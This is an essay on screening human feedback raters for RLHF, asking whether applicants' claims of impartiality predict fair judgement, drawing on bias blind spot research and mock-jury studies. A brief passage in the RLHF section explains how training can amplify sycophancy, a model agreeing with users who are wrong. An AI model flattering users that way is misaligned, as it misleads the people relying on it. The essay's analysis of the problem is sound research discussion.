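# Whether to trust self-reported impartiality when screening human feedback raters

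## What is a rater claiming when they say they can be impartial?

AI developers pay human feedback raters to compare or score a chatbot's answers, which helps them train the chatbot towards answers people prefer. In March 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether a model's bias could be separated from that of the company's employees. Altman said the raters' bias was the one that made him "most nervous", and Fridman went on to ask how OpenAI selected them.

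In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman said that selecting raters was the part "we understand the least well". He said OpenAI was good at pre-training, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, but was still working out how to choose raters, verify that they were representative, and use different raters for different places. Fridman objected that a person's social category is a shallow guide to how they judge, and said developers should look for people who rate well and can imagine how others see things. Altman agreed about the importance of imagining other views. He said he often asks people to make the best case for a belief they strongly disagree with, and that many seem unable even to pretend to try.

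That exercise makes applicants show what they can do. A cheaper method is to ask them whether they can set their opinions aside and judge fairly (an "impartiality question", however it is worded). Outsiders can't easily tell how much developers rely on such questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the collection of raters' judgements one of the most opaque parts of this training method. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders also don't know how much of the feedback behind the latest models comes from people rather than other AI models.

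### From raters' choices to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides it into three stages. First, the developer trains a language model on example requests paired with good responses. Next, raters see a request with two or more of the model's answers and say which they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

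The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices. Each choice carries little information. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer need not be good, only better than the alternative on the screen, and developers often reduce a graded preference ("much better", "slightly better") to a win or loss before training.

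Raters see only a sample of what the finished system will produce. In OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave*, an early account of the process, reviewers rate outputs for a range of example inputs, and the model generalises from those ratings to whatever users type. Any tendency in how raters judge the sample can therefore affect answers none of them saw.

Some kinds of rater error mostly cancel out over many comparisons. If one rater is tired and another misreads the question, for example, their mistakes point in different directions. Reward models tolerate a good deal of this kind of error. In experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels picked the better answer 84.3% of the time on a standard test where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, and to 75.7% when half were.

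Averaging doesn't remove a slant that many raters share. In an illustration with assumed numbers, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show a shared slant moving the preference for one of two equal answers from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters with the same slant would only make the estimate of 53% more precise. The last stage of training can enlarge the effect because it optimizes for high scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF turned a slight bias toward longer answers in the preference data into a dramatic one in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. If agreeable answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, training makes them more common. When the scores come from human preferences, Shapira and colleagues trace the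 bias to the people who supplied those preferences.

Some systematic errors don't do this kind of damage. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* also held steady, at 80.8% to 84.6%, when the experimenters applied "systematic shift" noise to the labels. Plausibly, the harmful biases are those tied to a recognisable feature of the answers that a reward model can learn to reward, such as length, flattery or a political position.

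### Three claims in one sentence

An applicant who says "I can be impartial" might mean "I have no leaning", "I can set my leaning aside", or, once the work has begun, "my leaning did not affect that judgement". Different evidence bears on each claim, and a person can easily be right about one and wrong about another.

An applicant who says "I have no leaning" is describing their own attitudes. A leaning here is any attitude or preference a person holds, whether or not it affects their judgements. Screeners could test the claim with an attitude questionnaire or by checking the applicant's past public statements. But people can only report the leanings they recognise as such, and hardly anyone would think to mention a fondness for long answers. The claim also matters less than it appears to, since someone with strong political opinions might still rate answers fairly.

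In American courts, a juror can have an opinion about a case and still count as impartial. *Rethinking Juror Impartiality* (Offit, 2025) traces this rule to *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), in which the Supreme Court thought it "impossible" to demand jurors with no preconceived notion of guilt or innocence. The Court held it sufficient that a juror could "lay aside his impression or opinion" and decide on the evidence in court. It still found that Irvin's jury fell short. Two-thirds of the jurors already believed him guilty, and some had said it would take evidence to change their minds. So although the rule allowed leanings, a strong enough leaning was a reason to doubt that jurors could put it aside.

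A rater who says "I can set my leaning aside" is making a prediction, and testing it requires a comparison with people who never had the leaning. *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, by Robertson, Yokum and Palmer, describes one way to get that comparison. The researchers gave half of a group of mock jurors a news article that portrayed the defendant very badly and that no court would have admitted as evidence. The other half read something irrelevant. Everyone then answered questions about whether they could be impartial, watched a recorded trial and gave a verdict. The researchers removed the people who had admitted bias only when they analyzed the results. If the remaining jurors could really put the article out of their minds, the two halves should have reached the same verdicts, but they did not.

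Researchers can't randomly assign lifelong political convictions to raters. The nearest equivalent is to test raters on matched pairs, which are items that are identical except for one feature that should not matter, such as a politician's party. A rater who scores the same speech higher when it comes from their own side has not set their political leaning aside, even if they said in the interview that they could.

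A rater who says "My leaning did not affect that judgement" is making a claim about a past choice. The claim is almost impossible to test for a single choice, because nobody can observe what the same rater would have chosen without the leaning. A developer can partly test it by showing the rater the same item weeks later with the party's name removed, or by looking for a pattern across several hundred of the rater's choices.

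Asking people to check their own work is weaker. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and reasons blind, and the analysis counted an answer as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it. This catches slips and changes of mind, but it would miss a consistent bias, because a biased annotator would give a slanted answer and later approve it.

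### Bias and disagreement

All of this assumes that there is one fair judgement for the rater to reach, and sometimes there isn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives everyday examples: one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long, or people want caution in a safety-critical setting but find it tiresome in casual conversation. Raters can disagree about these things without any of them being wrong.

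Chew and colleagues illustrate the two situations with examples. It is true that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, and an annotator who keeps marking that statement false for lack of medical knowledge is wrong. But two annotators asked whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive may consistently give opposite answers, each applying a coherent standard. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical check for telling which situation a task is in. If most of the disagreement comes from certain items that confuse everybody, the task behaves as though it has one right answer. If the disagreement varies with particular annotators, or with pairs of annotators who reliably accept each other's reasoning, the annotators are probably applying several standards. The researchers expect most real tasks to be a mixture.

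A statistical survey that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that the standard preference model assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences, and that ignoring their differences can distort the reward. Taking the majority view doesn't ensure neutrality either. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, gives the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as safe. Eckman and colleagues argue that when raters' characteristics correlate with their labels, different raters produce different labels and ultimately different models.

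Bias, in the narrow sense that works best here, is the effect on a judgement of something that the task says should not count. Suppose a rater compares two answers about rent control. If the instructions ask which answer is more accurate, and the rater marks down the accurate one because it helps the other political party, that is bias. If the instructions ask which answer the rater would rather receive, the rater's politics are part of what the developer asked for, and it makes little sense to ask the rater to set them aside. In that case the developer should worry about who the raters are, which is where Altman's representative sample is relevant.

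Even careful instructions reflect the values of whoever writes them. The blog post *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* (2023) observes that OpenAI's goals of helpful, truthful and harmless answers sound objective but still require subjective judgement. Altman similarly told Fridman that the world would never agree that any one version of GPT was unbiased. Asking raters whether they can be impartial can at most help with bias in the narrow sense, not with deciding whose values the instructions should contain.

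### What it takes for an answer to be informative

Suppose a developer has 100 applicants, 30 of whom would judge with a bias that matters for the task. The developer asks every applicant whether they can be impartial and hires those who say yes.

If 90% of each group say yes, the developer hires 27 biased applicants and 63 fair ones. The question removes ten applicants but leaves the biased share at 30%, the same as in the original pool. If only half of the biased applicants say yes, while the fair ones answer as before, the developer hires 15 biased people out of 78, or about 19%.

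An answer is "diagnostic" when biased and unbiased people give it at different rates, so that hearing it helps to tell them apart. The odds that an accepted applicant is biased equal the odds in the original pool (30 to 70) multiplied by the ratio of the biased applicants' yes rate to the fair applicants' yes rate. To get the biased share down to 5% in this example, no more than about 11% of the biased applicants could say yes. Screening can also increase the biased share. If biased people were more confident, and all of them said yes while only 80% of the fair ones did, 30 of the 86 people accepted would be biased. That is 35%, compared with the 30% expected from hiring at random.

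The example is simplified, since bias comes in degrees and a person may be biased on only one topic. But it shows why a high rate of confident answers, or an obviously sincere manner, doesn't establish whether the question identifies impartial raters. Testing that requires measuring bias separately and comparing the people who said yes with those who said no.

### Why juries are the nearest comparison

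Researchers have made that comparison most directly with mock jurors. During voir dire, the questioning before a trial, courts routinely ask prospective jurors whether they can be impartial. Lawyers call this "the magic question", according to Robertson and colleagues, because a juror who says yes will very probably survive a challenge. Offit cites a 1998 Georgia ruling that a juror's doubts about their own impartiality do not oblige the court to excuse them. Mock trials also let researchers create a bias on purpose and then see who can set it aside, which is much harder to do with opinions that raters already hold.

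The comparison with jurors is imperfect. A juror promises to be fair in one case, usually with a particular influence in mind, such as a news report or a connection to one of the parties. Offit notes that nearly all state courts treat impartiality as an orientation towards the case at hand, not as a fixed trait. A rater's promise has to cover thousands of small comparisons, made over weeks despite boredom and fatigue, on subjects nobody listed in advance. A bias too slight to change any verdict could still matter across that many comparisons. A verdict is also supposed to be based on the law and the evidence, whereas many of a rater's comparisons have no agreed right answer.

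Because raters make many judgments, a developer can also test an applicant on a few hundred trial comparisons, including matched pairs, and look at the results. A judge must decide about a juror before the juror has decided anything. Robertson and colleagues tested only one source of bias, pretrial publicity, and they allow that real jurors might judge themselves better than their volunteers did, or might be under more pressure to sound fair.

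## Why would a sincere person misjudge their own bias?

Some applicants who promise to be fair are probably saying what will get them hired. Others mean it and are still wrong, because the promise depends on facts about their own judgement that they can't easily check. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke explained why in a 1994 article on "mental contamination", their term for an unwanted judgement, feeling or reaction caused by mental processing that a person is unaware of or can't control. A rater who deliberately marks down the other party's answers doesn't fit this definition, because they want the result.

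Wilson and Brekke argued that to correct a biased judgement, a person has to notice the unwanted influence, want to correct it, know which way and how far it pushed them, and have enough control over their response to adjust it by the right amount. If they fail at any of these, their judgement will probably still be biased, perhaps in the opposite direction.

### An honest rater at each step

Suppose a rater named Ruth supports rent control and has sincerely told the developer that she can keep her politics out of her work. She has to pick the more accurate of two answers about rent control, and that answer includes evidence against the policy.

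Ruth reads that answer closely and finds a claim with no source. Her objection is correct, so it feels like ordinary care. She would have skimmed past the same gap in an answer she agreed with, but she never sees herself do that, so she has nothing to compare her reading with. She picks the worse answer without noticing any influence.

On another day Ruth notices that her politics are involved but doesn't think they need correcting. She has rented for twenty years and believes this helps her see which answer is realistic. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) describe how people may concede that experience or group identity has shaped their views, but feel that in their own case it has given them insight. Ruth would happily report her leaning if the developer asked about it, but she wouldn't call it a bias.

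If she wants to correct for her bias, she needs to know how large it is. Say her politics lead her to rate an unwelcome answer one point too low on a seven-point scale. If she adds two points to be safe, she now favours that answer. She could also be wrong about the direction of the bias, for instance if she is harder on weak arguments for rent control because they embarrass her side.

Even if Ruth knows the right correction, she may not be able to apply it. Adding a point to a score is easy, but in many rating tasks she would only choose the better of two answers. She would then have to read both as someone without her politics would, and keep doing so through two hundred comparisons in a day.

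The chances of failure at each step compound, so if Ruth got through each one 80% of the time (an invented figure), she would properly correct only about 41% of the judgements that needed it. The blog post *Overcoming Bias* quotes Wilson and Brekke's review of experiments in which researchers drew people's attention to a possible bias. In some experiments people corrected successfully, and in others they corrected too little, too much or not at all.

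### Looking inward and finding nothing

Bias is hard to notice in oneself partly because people look for it in their thoughts and motives. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) argue that people judge their own bias by this kind of introspection but judge other people's bias by behaviour. Much bias operates without awareness, so people who look inward tend to find nothing and take that as evidence that they are unbiased. Pronin and Kugler call this the introspection illusion.

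*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who finds a speaker attractive. They don't remember the attraction affecting their opinion of the speech, so they conclude that it didn't. When a friend who is also attracted to the speaker praises the speech, they suspect the friend of bias, because they can judge only by what the friend said. Scopelliti and colleagues also point to "naïve realism", the belief that one sees the world as it is, which makes a favourable verdict on oneself feel accurate.

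To test the idea, Pronin and Kugler gave people descriptions of common biases and asked how susceptible they, or other people, were to each. Participants also reported whether they had decided by trying to get inside the relevant person's head or by considering how well the description fitted the way people generally behave. People judging themselves relied more on the first method, and those judging others more on the second. *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, a set of five studies, found a similar pattern for conformity, from shopping to political views.

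*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 404 people and six biases, and the result did not fully hold up. Participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection when judging both themselves and others, although the preference was somewhat weaker when they judged themselves. People who relied more on introspection for themselves than for others saw themselves as slightly less biased than others, but this explained only about 1% of the variation between people. Both experiments asked participants to report how they had reached a judgement, which is the kind of report the theory gives reasons to distrust.

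The theory still seems to plausibly explain how an honest rater like Ruth could miss her own bias. But it doesn't explain well why some people are more confident of their fairness than others, which is what a developer choosing between applicants would want to know.

### How much less biased do people think they are?

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. Pronin, Lin and Ross first measured it in a survey of 24 Stanford students. They described eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, but called each an "effect" or "tendency" instead of a "bias". Students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). The mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

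Stanford students might reasonably think they reason better than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 0.8 points and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases, but it was still there overall. It also appeared among 76 travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport.

Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a rater defending a past choice. Participants took a test of social intelligence, learned whether they had succeeded or failed, and rated how valid the test was. Those who had succeeded rated it as more valid than those who had failed. Participants recognised this self-serving bias in another participant's rating but thought their own rating was free of it.

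The early samples were small, but the main finding has replicated well. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) ran three surveys with a total of 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They preregistered the surveys, publishing their plans before collecting data. The average gap between people's ratings of themselves and others was 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original study, and both are large by the usual conventions in psychology.

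| Study | Participants | Scale | Own bias | Others' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues | 24 Stanford students | 1–9 | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Pronin and colleagues | 30 Stanford students | 1–9 | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 45 Hong Kong students | 1–9 | 5.60 | 6.35 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 303 US online workers | 1–9 | 4.64 | 5.78 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 621 US online workers | 1–9 | 4.69 | 6.48 |
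| Mandel and colleagues | 653 US and Canadian adults | 1–7 | 4.20 | 4.73 |
| Mandel and colleagues | 404 US and Canadian adults | 1–7 | 4.36 | 4.84 |

These people rated themselves near the middle of the scale, a point the original survey labeled "somewhat", so they were not claiming to be free of bias. Most people seem willing to admit to ordinary human failings to some degree, and an applicant could do so while still believing they would be fair on a particular task.

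The replication differed from the original study on flaws that people easily notice in themselves, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. Pronin and colleagues found that Stanford students didn't rate themselves any better than their classmates on these flaws, which suggested that the blind spot is limited to flaws people can't see. With larger samples, Chandrashekar and colleagues found a gap of 0.34 standard deviations for the visible flaws too. Self-flattery therefore probably accounts for some of the blind spot, and the difficulty of seeing one's own biases adds to it.

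Telling people about the problem does little to change their minds. Chandrashekar and colleagues had participants in two of their samples compare their own personalities with other people's, then explained that most people rate themselves as better than average. Only 21% of one sample and 18% of the other then said that an objective measure would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Some of the rest could have been right, but the groups as a whole had rated themselves well above average.

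The most quoted figure comes from Scopelliti and colleagues, whose 14-item questionnaire scores a person's blind spot as the bias they see in the average American minus the bias they see in themselves. Rea (2015) reported in a Carnegie Mellon press release, *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot*, that only one adult in 661 claimed to be more biased than average. The paper's finding is a little narrower. About 85% of participants rated themselves as less biased consistently enough to pass a lenient statistical test, one person rated themselves as more biased consistently enough to pass it, and nearly 15% showed no clear difference either way.

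### Are they wrong, or just repeating what they were told?

Mandel and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires create part of the gap between people's ratings of themselves and their ratings of others, so the gap isn't necessarily a mistake in self-knowledge. A typical item begins by stating that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, then asks how much the average person shows it. A cooperative participant will more or less repeat that finding. The finding gives much less information about the participant, who is free to answer differently about themselves.

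If this is right, most people should rate others above the midpoint of the scale, and people's ratings of themselves should vary more than their ratings of others. Mandel and colleagues found both patterns in each of two experiments. In the first, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%.

An odd result in the first Stanford survey fits this explanation. The students also rated one of their parents, and gave the parent scores close to their own and well below those of the average American. They may have been flattering their families, or people may hesitate to apply a general statement to anyone they know well. Mandel and colleagues prefer the second reading, but the survey results are consistent with both.

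How people compare themselves with others also seems to matter. In three large studies, *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) found that people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, including bias from existing beliefs. The difference faded when participants predicted their own and other people's thoughts and behaviour at the same time.

The questionnaire wording doesn't explain why some participants saw self-serving bias in someone else's rating of a test but not in their own. Still, it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. A two-point gap could come from someone who badly underestimates their own bias, or from someone who sees themselves accurately and thinks poorly of everyone else. This matters for screening because applicants who answer an impartiality question describe only themselves.

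### What group averages can't tell a developer

If every applicant underestimated their own bias by exactly two points on a nine-point scale, the group would have a large blind spot. But a developer could still pick good raters by ranking the answers, because the applicant with the lowest self-rating would also be the least biased. Overestimates and underestimates could instead cancel out, leaving the group's average exactly right while each individual's answer was no better than a guess.

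So the blind spot alone doesn't show that asking is useless, but it is a bigger problem when the question allows only a yes or no. Suppose applicants say they are impartial whenever they believe their bias is below some level. If they all underestimate their bias by two points, nearly all of their estimates could fall below that level. Fair and biased applicants would then give the same answer, even though their estimates differ.

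A developer needs to know whether people who claim to be less biased actually are. Some of the blind spot researchers tested this, partly because of what Mandel and colleagues call the cognitive sophistication hypothesis, which holds that people with large blind spots are good reasoners who have correctly noticed that they are less biased than most.

According to Mandel and colleagues' summary of *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012), people who did better on measures of ability and reflective thinking had larger blind spots. But the size of a person's blind spot, whether overall or for a particular bias, had little to do with how they performed on tasks that measured the biases themselves. For example, people who thought they were unusually resistant to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, were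 generally no more resistant than anyone else.

Mandel and colleagues ran a further test in their second experiment, again with the 404 participants. For each of six biases, they wrote two versions of a task that a biased group would be expected to answer differently, and showed each person one version. They then checked whether the version made less difference to people with a large blind spot for that bias. They found this pattern for the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves the judgement of unrelated ones, but found no reliable relationship for the other five. The halo result had a p-value of 0.021, and with six independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 12% of the time.

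As in the 2012 study, people who scored higher on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20). They were also less susceptible to three of the six biases. The researchers checked whether these people claimed to be less biased because they actually were, and found no sign that this explained their larger blind spots. If a clever applicant is confident of being fairer than most people, an interviewer might therefore be wrong to treat that confidence as a further point in the applicant's favour.

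Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six sets of problems measuring general decision-making skill, such as ignoring money already spent and giving consistent answers when a question's wording changes. Blind spot scores were unrelated to performance on any of the six. In another sample of 101, people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (a correlation of −0.23).

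One of their results points the other way. In a later experiment, 297 people answered nine questions that tested for the "fundamental attribution error", explaining someone's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. Half had first read a short article about the error and how to avoid it, and the rest had read about something else. Scopelliti and colleagues emphasise that the training helped people with small blind spots more. But their regression also implies that, among people who got no training, each extra point of blind spot went with about 14% fewer errors, so those who claimed to be less biased than others were somewhat less biased on this one measure.

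These studies are evidence against a strong link between how biased people say they are and how biased they are, but they can't rule out a weak one. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 100 people would miss it about half the time. Mandel and colleagues used only one task per bias for each participant, so their measurements were noisy. A blind spot score also depends on a person's opinion of others, so it could hide a relationship between bias and self-ratings alone.

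A weak link between self-ratings and actual bias would not help a developer much anyway. Suppose the 30 most biased of the earlier 100 applicants are unacceptable, and the developer keeps the 50 who rate themselves as least biased. If self-ratings had a correlation of 0.2 with actual bias, and both followed a bell curve, about 24% of those kept would be unacceptable, compared with 30% of a random selection. Even a correlation of 0.5, far higher than these studies suggest, would only lower the share to about 16%.

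Blind spot scores may be better at predicting how raters respond to correction. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of household objects, then showed them someone else's estimates. People mostly kept to their own figures, but those with small blind spots moved about 22% of the way towards the other estimate, compared with about 16% for those with large ones. This might matter to developers who rely on guidelines and feedback to improve their raters, although the difference is small and estimating weights is quite different from judging political answers.

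### What people do know about themselves

Other research suggests that people know more about their own biases. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair, 2014), participants predicted their results on the Implicit Association Test before taking it. The test measures how quickly people pair different social groups with good or bad words. Participants' predictions for five pairs of groups were surprisingly accurate, given that psychologists had often described the test as revealing attitudes people don't know they have. The predictions were also more accurate than they would have been if participants had only a general idea of how most people would score.

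This bears mainly on the claim "I have no leaning". It suggests that people can often detect even leanings they wouldn't state as their considered opinion, if asked in the right way. Ruth could probably easily predict that she would react badly to criticism of rent control, but that wouldn't tell her whether the reaction had changed her choice between two particular answers.

The accuracy also mostly doesn't help with screening. Hahn and colleagues mainly tested whether people could predict how their own five results would rank from most to least biased. Someone could get this order exactly right and still not know whether they were more biased than the next applicant.

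Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied a task closer to a rater's job. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, with each option described by nine features, such as a home's size or a film's dialogue. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights.

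The reports were quite accurate. In the two studies of homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86, and in the study of films it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had considered only one feature, so they just had to name it. But when the researchers left such people out, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices and were paid for accuracy, which suggests that participants weren't merely inferring their preferences from what they had picked. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would do worse.

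Comparing two chatbot answers is also a choice between options with several features, including accuracy, length and tone. If the result carried over, raters might be able to say with some accuracy how much length had counted in their choices, and a developer could check their reports against the record of their choices. However, the people choosing homes were given a list of relevant features and were not told to ignore size, so they had no reason to deny using any of them. If a rater is told to ignore an answer's politics, an honest report that politics mattered would be an admission of having done the job badly. Morris and colleagues tested whether people know what they value, and their results don't show whether people are as good at noticing an influence they are trying to avoid.

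## Do mock jurors who say they can be fair judge more fairly?

American courts largely take jurors' word on whether they can avoid being influenced by news coverage of a case. In the murder trial reviewed in *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the judge asked prospective jurors who knew about the case whether they had formed an opinion, and dismissed one who admitted to having formed a belief about Mu'Min's guilt. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, eight of the twelve jurors who served had read or heard something about the case, but none said they had formed an opinion from it. The Court upheld the conviction.

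The Court has called it fair to assume that this method "usually identifies bias", as quoted in a research summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Researchers can test whether jurors who promise to be fair keep that promise by comparing them with people who never saw the news. Whether the promise identifies fairer people matters more to a developer, and testing that also requires comparing those jurors with others who saw the same news and admitted they might be biased.

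### A trial after a damaging news story

Yokum, Robertson and Palmer (2019) made both comparisons in *The Inability to Self-Diagnose Bias*. This law review article is the full report of the mock-jury study they summarised in the piece by Robertson and colleagues.

The researchers staged a civil case in which a patient sued for medical malpractice. Half of the mock jurors first read a damaging, inadmissible article about the defendant, and the control group read an irrelevant one. Everyone then answered questions about their impartiality that the researchers drew from Supreme Court guidance.

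The mock jurors then watched a 32-minute video of the trial. It included opening statements, the questioning of two expert witnesses by both sides, closing statements and realistic instructions from a judge. Each person decided alone whether the patient had proved negligence by the greater weight of the evidence. Those who found negligence also awarded damages for pain and suffering.

The people who admitted bias stayed for the trial, so the researchers could compare the verdicts with and without them. If people could recognize their own bias, excluding those who admitted it should have removed most of the article's effect.

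The damaging article biased people, leading to more verdicts against the defendant and larger awards. The great majority of mock jurors said they were certain they could consider only the evidence at trial, and removing those who were not certain did not reduce the bias. JD Supra reports that among people who had read the article, 52% found for the patient before this screening and 56% after it. The increase was not statistically significant, but screening was supposed to lower the figure.

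People who had read the damaging article and denied being biased were three times as likely as the control group to find for the patient. If these figures all describe the same participants, about 19% of the control group did so. Assuming the article turned nobody in the defendant's favour, it would have changed about a third of its readers' verdicts (52% minus 19%). A perfect screening question would have removed exactly those 33 of every 100 readers, leaving 67, of whom 19 would have found for the patient anyway. That is 28%, half the actual rate among readers who denied being biased.

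The same failure appeared in damages, where the median award from readers who denied bias was five times the control group's. This comparison presumably covers only people who found negligence, since most of the control group would have awarded nothing. The few control jurors who found negligence had been persuaded by the trial alone, so one might have expected fairly large awards from them.

The damaging article biased the group that read it, but it also made no detectable difference to how likely people were to admit bias. This is probably the most useful result for screening, because it means the self-reports did not help identify who was biased.

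### How much the few admissions can show

Robertson and colleagues conclude that jurors' self-diagnoses "do not provide any evidence regarding their actual impartiality", partly because people who admitted bias were no more likely than others to find for the patient. But so few people admitted bias that this comparison is weak.

Suppose 200 people read the damaging article and 20 of them admitted bias (both numbers are invented). The difference in verdicts between those 20 and the other 180 would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. If the people who admitted bias really were 20 points more likely to find for the patient, an experiment of this size would miss that difference about 60% of the time.

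The published percentages give some reason to doubt that people who admitted bias were the most biased. If one reader in five had admitted bias, the rise from 52% to 56% would mean that only 36% of those who admitted it found for the patient. The difference could easily be due to chance. Or people who worry about an influence may work harder to correct for it. If so, a developer that rejected every applicant with doubts would lose some of its most careful raters.

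The screening's failure doesn't depend on this small group, however. If one reader in ten had admitted bias, and all of them would have found for the patient, removing them would have lowered the rate only from 52% to about 47%. Even if the question had caught only people who would find for the patient, about a quarter of the readers would have had to fail it to remove most of the article's effect, and the great majority passed.

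The comparison of admission rates is also more reliable, because it uses everyone in the experiment. With 200 people in each group, the experiment would detect a rise in admissions from 10% among control jurors to 20% among readers of the damaging article about four times in five. It might miss a smaller rise, but a smaller rise would hardly matter to a developer. Suppose that 20% of the 30 biased applicants in the earlier example, and 10% of the 70 fair ones, said they could not be fair. The developer would hire the remaining 24 biased people and 63 fair ones, so the biased share would fall only from 30% to about 28%.

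So the study gives strong evidence that the question fails to screen out this kind of bias, but weaker evidence on whether an admission of bias should be taken seriously. A developer could reasonably ignore a yes but still follow up on a no.

### Asking about other jurors

People see bias more readily in others than in themselves, so in further experiments with the same articles and trial, the researchers asked mock jurors about other jurors who had read the same article. They asked whether there was a significant risk that those jurors would be unable to consider the evidence impartially, and whether those jurors would base their verdict only on the evidence. The first question began by assuring the mock jurors that the questioner understood they would do their best to be fair, which presumably made it easier to answer frankly.

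Many more people acknowledged a risk of bias when asked the new question. Mock jurors readily conceded that the article would affect someone else but insisted that it would not affect them. Robertson and colleagues found this promising because it suggested that the new question avoided some of the pressure to sound like a good citizen. But the question seemed to screen out too many people, perhaps more than a court could spare.

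The researchers also couldn't confirm that the answers were any more accurate. Even control jurors, who had read nothing damaging, were more likely to attribute bias to other people than to themselves, so some of the answers may have reflected a general opinion of human nature. Unless people who expect others to be biased are more biased themselves, rejecting them shrinks the jury pool without making it less biased.

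That could well happen, because the question is mostly about the article. Two people can agree that an article would prejudice most readers even if it prejudiced one of them more than the other. The question might be more useful to a developer if it asked current raters which topics or details would sway their colleagues. Even if the answers didn't help with hiring, they could help the developer decide what to hide from raters.

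Robertson and colleagues suggest that courts could instead disqualify jurors based on facts, sending them to a different trial if they saw the prejudicial story, have had the same injury or know one of the parties. This would have worked in the experiment, where the researchers knew who had read the article. But it would also have removed many people unnecessarily, since about two-thirds of the readers would apparently have reached the same verdict without reading the article.

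The Jury Expert's *Pretrial Publicity, Voir Dire, and Challenges for Cause* (2013), an article for trial consultants, raises the further objection that the only people who have seen no coverage of a famous case may be those who take no interest in the news, and that they aren't obviously the best jurors. The problem would be worse with raters, because a developer that wanted people with no exposure to political argument would have almost nobody to hire.

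### Do earlier experiments agree?

An earlier study also found that people break these promises. In 1975, Sue, Smith and Pedroza gave mock jurors negative publicity about a criminal defendant and asked whether they could still reach a fair verdict. Those who said they could were more likely to convict than people who had seen no such publicity, according to the same Jury Expert article. *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (The Jury Expert, 2014) reports that Dexter, Cutler and Moran (1992) similarly found bias in mock jurors who had promised to be impartial and disregard publicity. Dexter and her colleagues also tried a longer form of questioning, but it did not reduce the effect of the publicity.

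Both results compare people who promised to be fair with people who had nothing to set aside. They show that the promise was unreliable, but people who made it might still have been fairer than people who declined to. Only the malpractice study clearly tested that too, so its weak comparison between people who admitted bias and people who denied it matters.

Moran and Cutler (1991) surveyed members of the public about real cases in the news. People who knew more about a case were more inclined to think the defendant guilty, but they were no less likely to say they could be impartial. This resembles the equal admission rates in the malpractice study, and these respondents had come across the publicity in ordinary life. But the survey measured opinions before any trial, and evidence might have changed some of them.

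People don't seem to notice their own bias more easily when publicity is more vivid. When experimenters showed people coverage of an actual case, television reports biased them more than newspaper articles did, but they were still unaware of their bias.

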